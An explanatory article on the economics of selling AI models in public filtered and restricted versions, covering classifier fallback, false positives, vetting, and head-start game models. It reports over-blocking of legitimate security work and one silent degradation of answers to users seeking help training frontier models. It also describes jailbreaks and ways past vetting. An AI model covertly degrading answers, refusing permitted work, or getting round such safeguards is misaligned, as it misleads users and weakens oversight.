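# Market effects of splitting AI models into public and restricted versions by dangerous capability

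## How one AI model is sold as several products

Some developers sell a single AI model in several versions, which differ in how much dangerous work a customer can do with them. The clearest case dates from 9 June 2026, when the American company Anthropic released one model as two products. Any customer can buy Claude Fable 5, the public version, which has filters that block hazardous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version, and supplied it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Both versions had the same price per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Vetting, a check on who a customer is and what the access is for, therefore kept most customers away from Mythos 5.

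OpenAI had started a similar scheme in February. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading laboratories as converging on "selective access", a way to control their most capable security models and still earn money from them. Under this arrangement, filters that block criminals also block security researchers without approval, and the company selling the model decides whom to approve. Customers who run into too many filters may switch to a competitor with fewer. The safety of everyone's software also depends partly on who can look for its flaws first.

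### Why the wording of a request is not enough

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw to attack a system. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to repair them, and attackers need to find them to break in, so finding them is a dual-use capability, meaning one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to patch a product or from someone planning to break into it. An AI developer can tell these apart only by looking beyond the request to learn who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

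The problem became pressing as models got good at hacking. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when testers directed it to. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, the model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

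### What happens to a security request

Suppose a customer gives Fable 5 the source code of a web server and asks for an exploit against it. The request first passes through classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as hazardous. The cybersecurity classifier is meant to catch requests like this one, so it stops Fable 5 from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, replies instead, and the customer sees a notice of the switch.

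Anthropic calls this handover "fallback" and prefers it to an outright refusal because Opus 4.8 is still a strong model. A customer whose harmless question trips the filter will usually still get a decent answer, but one with a hard security problem gets the weaker model where the stronger one would have helped, as Anthropic intends. Fallback also applies to requests about biology and chemistry, and to suspected attempts at distillation, the extraction of a model's abilities to train a competing one.

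The notice had one exception at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic silently lowered the quality of answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models, then, after heavy criticism, switched to a disclosed fallback within days.

The current public version still uses this mechanism, with small changes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged security requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most applications, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Businesses that build products on the model through its programming interface have to configure the fallback themselves.

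Fable and Mythos customers use the same model unless a classifier triggers. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. It attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

### The safety margin

A classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, which is a false positive. Harmful and harmless security requests look alike, so tightening the filter to block more of the harmful ones also blocks more of the harmless ones, and the developer has to choose which error to accept more of.

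Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that are blocked. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that this would frustrate users, because it wanted to sell the model's other abilities to the general public.

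In a later and more detailed account, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Classifiers should block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Classifiers should block it until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
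| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Many requests pass, but the safety margin blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Requests should pass; any block is probably a false positive |

The split affects the market most in the high-risk dual-use category, because Anthropic describes these activities as part of the daily work of security professionals. When the filter blocks a penetration tester here, it is working as designed, and the tester can get past it only by being vetted.

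The line between the high-risk and low-risk categories also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that only Fable could find, but it sees a benefit in letting Fable find and fix those that many other models can also find. The range of permitted work should therefore grow as rival models improve. Some of these rivals are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot force a classifier on people who run their own copies, as it can on those who use the model on its servers. In February, OpenAI predicted that many models with security skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

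The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behaviour. If the filter's boundary lies well short of the dangerous requests, a narrow jailbreak may get a user past it and still yield only something that was probably harmless. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat the margin. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding one for Fable 5, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

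The number of people the margin inconveniences is harder to establish. At launch, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News points out, this figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the rate of false positives across all sessions. It is also an average across all customers, who mostly do work outside the blocked categories. The rate must be far higher for security researchers, whose ordinary work falls within those categories.

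Early reactions suggest that the filters caught harmless questions, even from lay users. Understanding AI's reviewer triggered a downgrade the day after launch by asking "What is protein?" Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first.

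### Three ways to split a product line

Fable and Mythos use the same parameters but have different filters. A developer can lift one filter and leave another in place, so one model can become three or four products without further training. For example, Anthropic's launch plans included a programme that would give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

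OpenAI has gone further and trained separate models for approved customers. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes as a version of its general model, GPT-5.4, given additional training to be "cyber-permissive". The model refuses legitimate security work less often and can help analyse compiled software for flaws without the source code. OpenAI offered it to the highest tiers of its trusted-access programme, in which customers prove their identity and purpose to get a restricted version or looser filters.

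Companies train a second model, even though removing filters is easier, because a model also learns during training to decline certain requests and still declines them without the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different versions completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal filters. Removing the filters for approved customers raised this only to 2.0%, because the model had been trained to decline such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the separately trained version, completed 95.0%.

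However, the test covers only the most aggressive security work, and OpenAI built it to measure refusals rather than skill. The company recommends the general model with looser filters for code review or malware analysis. The specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than Sol on one benchmark at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. It did worse on an evaluation that involved finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

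OpenAI used both methods with its previous generation of models. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a customer asking for code that exploits a published vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. When OpenAI loosens the filters for a vetted customer, the same model writes the exploit and the documentation. It still refuses to run the exploit against a live website, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to permit more requests and that customers should not expect it to be much more capable.

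The remaining method is to release a model early to chosen partners but not to the public. Anthropic did this in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it supplied through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend or maintain critical software. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the purpose was to give defenders more time to harden their systems. Roughly 50 partners took part in the first weeks, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

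Early access of this kind gives approved partners a head start that shrinks when a public version arrives. Fable 5 came less than three months after the Preview, at under half the token price. The partners kept some advantage, but it now came from filters on the public version instead of earlier access. In June the public got the model's general abilities, while its strongest security abilities stayed with the partners, who could now upgrade to Mythos 5.

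### From February to November 2026

The two companies have since renamed and replaced most of these products, some of them twice. The main steps, all in 2026, were these:

- 5 February: OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, together with the model GPT-5.3-Codex.
- April: Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos Preview. On 14 April OpenAI added further access tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber.
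- 7 May: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It suspended both on 12 June after a US government order and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.
- 10 August: OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser filters, and Daybreak Red offers the specially trained ones, at that point GPT-5.6-Cyber.
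- 1 September: Anthropic replaced its pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again had identical parameters, as the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted. On the same day OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its forthcoming model Astra was the first to reach "Critical", a rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When Astra went on general sale, OpenAI held back part of its security capability, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.
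- 5 November: OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, once more a single model at a single price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that want Mythos to two application schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biomedical researchers.

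## Theory: separating buyers by price, by vetting or by time

Economists call it versioning when a firm sells several qualities of one product so that different buyers choose different ones. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, give the example of an information seller with 100 customers. Forty are impatient and would pay $100 for immediate access but only $40 for delayed access. The other sixty are patient and would pay $50 for immediate access or $30 for delayed access. If the seller offers only the immediate version, its best price is $50, which all 100 customers will pay, bringing in $5,000.

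Selling two versions brings in more, but the seller can't charge each group the most it would pay. If the immediate version costs $100 and the delayed one $30, an impatient customer gains nothing from buying the immediate version and $10 from buying the delayed one, so she buys the delayed one. To sell her the immediate version, the seller has to cut its price to $90. Revenue is then $5,400. If the seller could identify the impatient customers, say because they all worked at investment houses, it could sell everyone the immediate version, charging those customers $100 and the rest $50, and earn $7,000.

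*Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) distinguishes two ways for sellers to separate customers. They can set terms by traits they observe, such as age or student status, or they can design the versions so that customers sort themselves. Vetting relies on observed traits, while an open price list lets buyers sort themselves by what they will pay. That suits an ordinary seller, but an AI developer who wants to keep attackers away from a model needs to separate people by what they will do with it, and willingness to pay may be a poor guide to that.

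### Filtered models as damaged goods

*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) studies manufacturers who spend money to make part of their output worse so that they can charge two prices. The standard example is IBM's laser printer. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), IBM released a cheaper, slower printer in 1990, and PC Magazine discovered that it was the same machine with a few extra chips to slow it down. The low price attracted new customers, and the low speed kept offices that needed a fast printer from switching to the cheaper one.

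*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) works out when a seller with market power profits from offering a damaged version of a product alongside the full one, if both cost the same to make. The damage has to remove a larger share of the product's value for the buyers who value it most. If it removes the same share for everyone, the seller earns more by offering only the full version. The ideal damage leaves the basic functions intact for ordinary buyers and removes whatever high-value buyers would pay extra for.

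A filtered model fits this description in some respects. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra classifiers, which Anthropic has to build and run. The classifiers hardly affect a novelist, but they block much of what a penetration tester wants the model for. Jailbreaks also have a precedent in McAfee's example of a Sharp DVD player. A plastic cover on its remote control hid the button needed to play European discs, and owners cut a hole in the cover to reach it.

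A firm damages a good so that it can charge more for the undamaged version, but Mythos 5 costs no more than Fable 5. Fable 5's filter exists because some customers would use the missing feature to harm other people, whereas a customer who speeds up a cheap printer harms nobody. The comparison with damaged goods also doesn't fit every restricted model, since the restricted version took the extra work in the case of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

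Whether damaging a product is bad for society depends on what the seller would have done otherwise. Varian's test is whether the cheaper version reaches customers who would have got nothing without it. If it does, versioning probably increases welfare, and Deneckere and McAfee found that it can leave the seller and all the buyers better off. Fable 5 passes this test if the alternative was no public release, which was Anthropic's position on its most capable model in the spring of 2026. If the alternative was an unfiltered public release, security researchers are worse off with the filter, and one has to weigh their loss against the attacks it prevents. The classic models can't be used for this comparison because they don't include buyers who use the product to harm third parties.

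### Price when one of the buyers is an attacker

Suppose the full version of a model is worth F to a buyer and costs P, while the filtered version is worth f and costs p. Provided the full version is worth its price at all, the buyer chooses it when

F − P ≥ f − p, which is the same as F − f ≥ P − p.

Lifting the filter must be worth at least the surcharge to the buyer, which economists call a self-selection condition. This condition explains the $90 limit in the example above. Getting the information early is worth $60 to an impatient customer ($100 − $40), so the immediate version can cost at most $60 more than the delayed one.

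An attacker faces the same condition. For an attacker, F − f is the additional money to expect from crime once the filter is gone. Price can therefore keep attackers out and defenders in only if

attacker's expected gain < surcharge ≤ what the defender can pay.

The most that defenders can pay may be far below what the model is worth. A volunteer who maintains software used by millions of people might do enormous good with the full version, but almost all of the benefit goes to the users, and the volunteer has to pay out of a small budget.

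*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which the attacker is a criminal who wants money. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. That cost used to be high, so criminals had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target and running the same crude attack on millions of people. They mostly ignored software with few users, because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs more than a thousandth as much as one for a program with 10 million.

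Carlini and colleagues expected language models to remove this trade-off by finding easy flaws in obscure software and tailoring the extortion to each victim. They expected models to be little help to sophisticated attackers with a single rich target, because models were then worse than human experts at finding flaws. Claude Mythos Preview has since made that assumption outdated, so estimates of an attacker's expected gain now have to include rich targets too.

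The following invented figures show what this does to a surcharge. A bank's security team can pay $60,000 a month to have the filter lifted. A volunteer maintainer can pay $200. A ransomware gang thinks the full version would give it an additional 2% chance each month of collecting a $2 million ransom, so it would pay up to $40,000. (The size of the ransom is realistic: *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts average payouts above $2 million.)

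| Buyer | Can pay per month | Surcharge of $150 | Surcharge of $5,000 | Surcharge of $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $60,000 | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Ransomware gang | $40,000 | Buys | Buys | Priced out |
| Volunteer maintainer | $200 | Buys | Priced out | Priced out |

No surcharge can price out the gang without also pricing out the volunteer. A moderate surcharge, anywhere between $200 and $40,000, prices out only the volunteer, which removes a defender and leaves the attacker in place. There is some evidence that cost already excludes defenders. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that high token costs and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently.

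Price works better against cheap, large-scale misuse. Suppose a criminal has broken into 100,000 home computers and wants a model to search the files on each one for blackmail material. The criminal expects to make 5 cents per computer and pay 2 cents for the model's work, for a total profit of $3,000. If the token price is five times as high, the work costs 10 cents per computer and the criminal loses $5,000. The volunteer, who needs one $20 scan of one program, now pays $100 and can still afford it. The criminal's bill grows with the number of victims and the margin on each is thin, so a modest price rise can eliminate the profit.

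A high price only deters attackers who need the expensive model for every victim. If the model writes an exploit once and the attacker reuses it, the price is a fixed cost spread over all the victims and hardly matters. The deterrent also disappears when a cheaper model can do the job, and *Ransomware 3.0* notes that small open-weight models can bring an attacker's model costs close to zero.

### Vetting and its errors

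A developer can also vet customers, granting access based on evidence of their identity and purpose rather than their budget. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that defenders apply for access and, for higher levels, give details of the intended use and the people involved. The developer or a third party then runs "know your customer" checks like those banks use, and grants or denies access. Approved users log in with hardware security keys. The developer may require them to requalify regularly, or may end their access when a particular job is done. For the riskiest models, the proposal includes secured terminals in controlled buildings.

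Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 1% are malicious. The checks catch 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 10% of the legitimate ones:

| | Applicants | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 8,910 | 990 |

Only about one in 1,800 of the people admitted is malicious, but 91% of the people turned away are legitimate. Attackers are so rare among the applicants that even a modest error rate for legitimate ones produces many more wrong rejections than right ones.

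Stricter checks reject more legitimate applicants for each additional attacker they stop. If the developer catches 99% of malicious applicants but rejects 30% of legitimate ones, it admits one attacker instead of five and turns away 2,970 legitimate applicants instead of 990, which is 495 more wrong rejections for each additional attacker stopped. This might be worthwhile if one attacker with the full model could do catastrophic damage, but it is hard to justify if the attacker could get a similar model elsewhere.

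The example also assumes that everyone applies once. An attacker with a 5% chance of being admitted has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if each attempt uses a new identity and the developer fails to connect them. Requalifying users through a second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the five admitted attackers to 0.25 on average, but it would also remove 891 of the 8,910 legitimate users.

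Even if vetting admits only the right people, others may still get access to the model. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite its tight restrictions. In the example, anyone who stole a login from one of the 8,910 legitimate users could use the model without being vetted, which is why *Asymmetry by Design* strongly emphasises authentication after approval.

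Vetting also lets a developer charge buyers different prices. If it knows that one applicant maintains free software and another works for a bank, it can charge them differently, much as the information seller above could earn $7,000 by knowing its customers' employers. It could also give the maintainer free access without worrying that many attackers will take up the offer. Vetting therefore removes the safety reason for a high price, though the developer may still have a commercial one.

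### A head start for defenders

Sellers also commonly make a worse version of a product by delaying it. Publishers bring out the paperback months after the hardback. McAfee sent next-day and second-day parcels to four addresses through FedEx, and found that the company had held three of the four second-day parcels in Los Angeles for a day. With dual-use AI models, the delay can serve defence instead, as in Project Glasswing. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, so they recommended giving defenders early access.

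*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of how long the head start should be as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an adversary. The laboratory moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of rounds. The defender and the adversary then race over one or more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

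The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. It can then attack in every round, doing less damage as more users install the patch. It can also find the flaw by waiting for the patch and working backwards. Each player attempts one step per round, and the chance of success depends on which generation of model the player has. The laboratory wants to maximise the defender's welfare minus a fixed cost for each round in which it withholds the model from the adversary.

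Landolt and colleagues set a round at seven days. They based the speed at which users install patches on industry data, which put the average time to fix a flaw at about 63 days, or nine rounds. They had no direct measurements of the success rates, so they gave benchmark results to five AI "experts" and asked for estimates. Each expert was GPT-5.1 playing a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. On average, the panel gave Claude Mythos Preview a 31% chance per round of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, compared with 22% and 14% for its predecessor in the study, Claude Opus 4.6.

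The head start matters because of these rates. A step with a 25% success rate takes four rounds on average, and adding up the average waits gives the expected length of each side's path. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the adversary has an exploit after about 7 rounds and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the adversary is still using Opus 4.6, its exploit takes almost 12 rounds, so the patch goes out first. In the full game, the players also choose which flaw to work on and the adversary can learn from patches, but the defender's advantage still comes from the adversary taking longer to develop an exploit.

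Giving both sides better models at the same time doesn't achieve this. When Landolt and colleagues moved both players from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, up to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22 on a scale where one unit is the damage from one round of attack on a completely unpatched system. The defender patches faster, but the adversary starts attacking sooner, and users install patches no faster than before.

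For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best choice in the game was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, this lowered the frequency of attacks by only about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 units. The game has no filtered public version, so we can't use it to judge whether the actual gap of less than three months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was too short. Landolt and colleagues leave such safeguards to future work.

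The 168-day figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions. It applies to a game with two vulnerabilities, and with only one the best window falls to 12 rounds, or 84 days. It also depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume because they had no public data to measure it. Their value of 0.05 units per round is inside the range where a limited window beats both a public release and permanent secrecy. They say the model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

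The finding in favor of some head start is more robust. Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random within the panel's range of disagreement, and exclusive early access was still the best choice in 95% of 150 trials for the step to Mythos Preview, and in at least 80% for every earlier step they examined. However, these trials vary only the success rates. They still assume that the adversary has nothing better than the previous generation until the laboratory decides otherwise, so no rival releases an equivalent model, nobody steals this one, and no attacker gets through the vetting. They also treat all defenders as a single player who can watch the adversary's progress, which leaves out differences between defenders such as a bank and a volunteer.

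### What happens when attackers find a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops the rule that attackers have to wait. In this model they can obtain a substitute at any time, whether by stealing the model, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a comparable one. A head start then protects people only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With random waiting times, the probability of this is

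μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years. A rate of 4 per year means an average wait of three months.

In an example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then has only an 11% chance of success, and an infinitely long one would barely do better, because attackers usually finish first. The formula can also be applied to the 168 days from *The Oracle's Gambit*. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, in which defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a window of that length succeeds 58% of the time. This falls to 37% if attackers need only three months, and to 10% if defenders also need two years.

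Nobody has measured these waiting times, but there are hints that substitutes arrive quickly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation published on 30 April 2026, the same month Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In it, another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. Attackers might not be able to use that model freely, since its developer could restrict it too. Open-weight models are a more direct substitute. Commey reports the institute's finding that the best of them matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A window of 168 days, about five and a half months, is in the middle of that range.

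Substitutes also change who bears the delay. A state agency or an organised criminal group may have several ways to get a comparable model, while a small hospital or a volunteer has few. If attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do, restriction leaves those defenders without the capability while the attackers have it. Restriction may still be justified, because it can stop opportunists who would misuse a public model but would never go to the trouble of stealing one, and because a developer can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

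Commey compared four policies in a larger model that includes these effects: permanent control, a head start followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open weights with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control was best almost as often as immediate open weights with safeguards. Permanent control did best where opportunistic misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes.

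A record of how fast approved defenders turn access into installed patches would settle the matter, but closed programmes make that hard to obtain. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that when only a small circle has a model, the public can't tell whether it has reduced the total amount of security work or just moved it onto the people who maintain the software. Commey therefore wants developers to tie a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date.

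A developer may not want the window that is best for everyone else. Controlled access protects its subscription revenue and gives it data on how customers use the model. Commey notes that the developer keeps these benefits even if the restriction gives defenders no useful time. This can lead to too much restriction. A developer that gains from wide adoption but doesn't bear the harm from the resulting misuse may instead release too much too soon.

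## Theory: how competition affects the strictness of filters

A developer's private interest can also distort how strictly it filters its public version. Blocking a harmless request annoys a customer, who may leave, whereas missing an attack mostly hurts people who have no contract with the developer. The filter's strictness therefore depends on how easily customers can leave and how much of the harm the developer has to pay for.

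### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. A public version receives B harmless requests and A harmful attempts each month. Its filter blocks a share f of the harmless requests (the false-positive rate) and lets through a share m of the harmful attempts (the miss rate). The developer earns a profit π on each harmless request, and a blocked customer leaves with probability σ. Each harmful attempt that gets through does damage H, and the developer bears a share λ of it through lawsuits, fines or lost reputation. It picks the filter that minimises

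πσBf + λHAm.

Society loses the value of every blocked answer, v, whether or not the customer leaves, and it bears all of the harm. It would pick the filter that minimises

vBf + HAm.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful attempts, each successful attempt does $50,000 of damage, and both π and v are $1. The developer has three filters to choose from:

| Filter | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful attempts let through | Cost to society |
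|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 1% | 50,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Medium | 2% | 3% | 20,000 | 3 | $170,000 |
| Loose | 0.5% | 10% | 5,000 | 10 | $505,000 |

Society prefers the strict filter. Whether the developer agrees depends on σ and λ:

| Chance that a blocked customer leaves (σ) | Share of harm the developer bears (λ) | Cost of strict | Cost of medium | Cost of loose | Developer picks |
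|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $17,000 | $50,500 | Strict |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | $45,000 | $31,000 | $54,000 | Medium |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | $41,000 | $19,000 | $14,000 | Loose |

In the last row, the developer saves $27,000 by choosing the loose filter over the strict one, but nine more attacks get through and do $450,000 of damage. The strict filter is still better for society, because σ and λ only change who pays.

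There are reasons to expect a low λ and a high σ in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Cybercrime fits this description, since a hospital hit by ransomware may never learn which model wrote the exploit. The report also warns that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

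However, σ depends on more than the number of rivals. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a business that builds an application on one developer's model. As the business learns how that model behaves, adapting models from the same family gets cheaper, which makes switching less attractive. A company with two years of such experience might tolerate many false positives that would drive away a new customer. If the experience carries over to other developers' models, the company can switch more easily, so σ should be higher.

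The formula also assumes that the developer weighs its costs calmly, which people in a race may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a simplified two-player race chose less safe development. A developer that is losing customers might therefore loosen its filter further than its costs justify, though a two-player game is only weak evidence about a large company.

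### When a developer is too strict

Dividing the developer's cost by λ doesn't change which filter is cheapest, and it makes the comparison with society easier:

(πσ/λ)Bf + HAm.

This is society's formula with πσ/λ in place of v, so the developer tends to be too loose if πσ/λ is greater than v and too strict if it is smaller. The developer bears a share πσ/v of the cost of false positives and a share λ of the cost of attacks, and it tends to favor the error for which its share is smaller. In the first row of the table above, both shares are 10%, so the developer makes the same choice as society would, even though it bears only a tenth of the total cost.

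A developer can choose an overly strict filter when blocked requests are worth much more to society than to the developer. Suppose v is $5 because many of the blocked requests come from people repairing software that others rely on. Society's costs are then $300,000 for the strict filter, $250,000 for the medium one and $525,000 for the loose one, so the medium filter is best for society. But the developer still earns only $1 per request and, with σ and λ both at 0.1, stays with the strict filter.

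A developer may also bear an unusually large share of the harm. If one publicised attack leads a government to suspend the developer's product or large customers to cancel their contracts, the developer could lose more than the victims did, which would put λ above 1. If customers have no other supplier, σ is close to zero and false positives cost the developer almost nothing. It then picks the strictest filter available, as long as it bears any of the harm.

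Small mismatches rarely change the developer's choice here because it has only three filters. It picks the strict one whenever πσ/λ is below about $3.33 and the loose one only above about $23.33. A real classifier has a threshold that the developer can adjust gradually, so smaller changes in σ or λ would have some effect.

### What a restricted version changes

A developer that offers a restricted version loses fewer of the professionals its public filter blocks. Suppose σ is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, so the developer picks the medium filter. If it then introduces a restricted version that keeps three quarters of the customers who would otherwise have left, σ falls to 0.2. The strict filter now costs the developer $15,000 and the medium one $19,000, so it can switch the public version to the strict filter, which lets through one attack instead of three. Society also loses less from each false positive,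 because some of the people blocked can do their work on the restricted version.

The restricted version only helps retain customers who pass the vetting. A volunteer maintainer whose application fails, or who never applies, is as likely to leave as before. If the developer admits mainly large organisations, the pressure to loosen the public filter may ease only a little, since it still blocks independent researchers and small firms. The calculation also leaves out attackers who get into the restricted version.

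Selling a restricted version can also give the developer a reason to keep the public version poor. Suppose that when the public version blocks a harmless request, half of the affected customers upgrade, 20% leave, and the rest stay. If each upgrade adds 80 cents of profit per blocked request and each departure loses $1, the developer gains an average of 40 cents from upgrades and loses 20 cents from departures, so it makes a net profit of 20 cents on each false positive.

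A fourth, very strict filter blocks 15% of harmless requests and still misses 0.9% of harmful attempts, so it is barely safer than the strict filter. Without the upgrade revenue, it would cost the developer $34,500, compared with $15,000 for the strict filter. With the revenue, it earns the developer a net gain of $25,500, compared with $5,000 for the strict filter. But moving from the strict filter to the very strict one raises society's cost from $75,000 to $120,000, even if everyone who upgrades gets back the full value of the blocked answer.

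This incentive depends on the restricted version earning more. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same token price, so Anthropic earns no more per token when a customer moves from one to the other, although it may sell more tokens. A developer can also profit from the gap in capability between the versions without charging more for the restricted one. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells model access to companies building applications and also sells a competing application. If the provider withholds its best model from those companies, their products get worse relative to its own. Its gain from doing so increases with the capability gap and with the share of customers it excludes.

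Besanson put the cybersecurity gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best public model at the time, at 25–40%, and the share of paying customers excluded at about 95%. The conditions for such a gain therefore existed in April 2026, but that does not mean Anthropic acted on them. The paper noted no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code, its own programming tool, over rival tools built on its models. Besanson also accepted that a restricted release can benefit society if the withheld capability endangers others. Since a developer would restrict the model whether it sought the gain or wanted to prevent harm, the paper proposed that developers disclose their tiers and a path to wider release.

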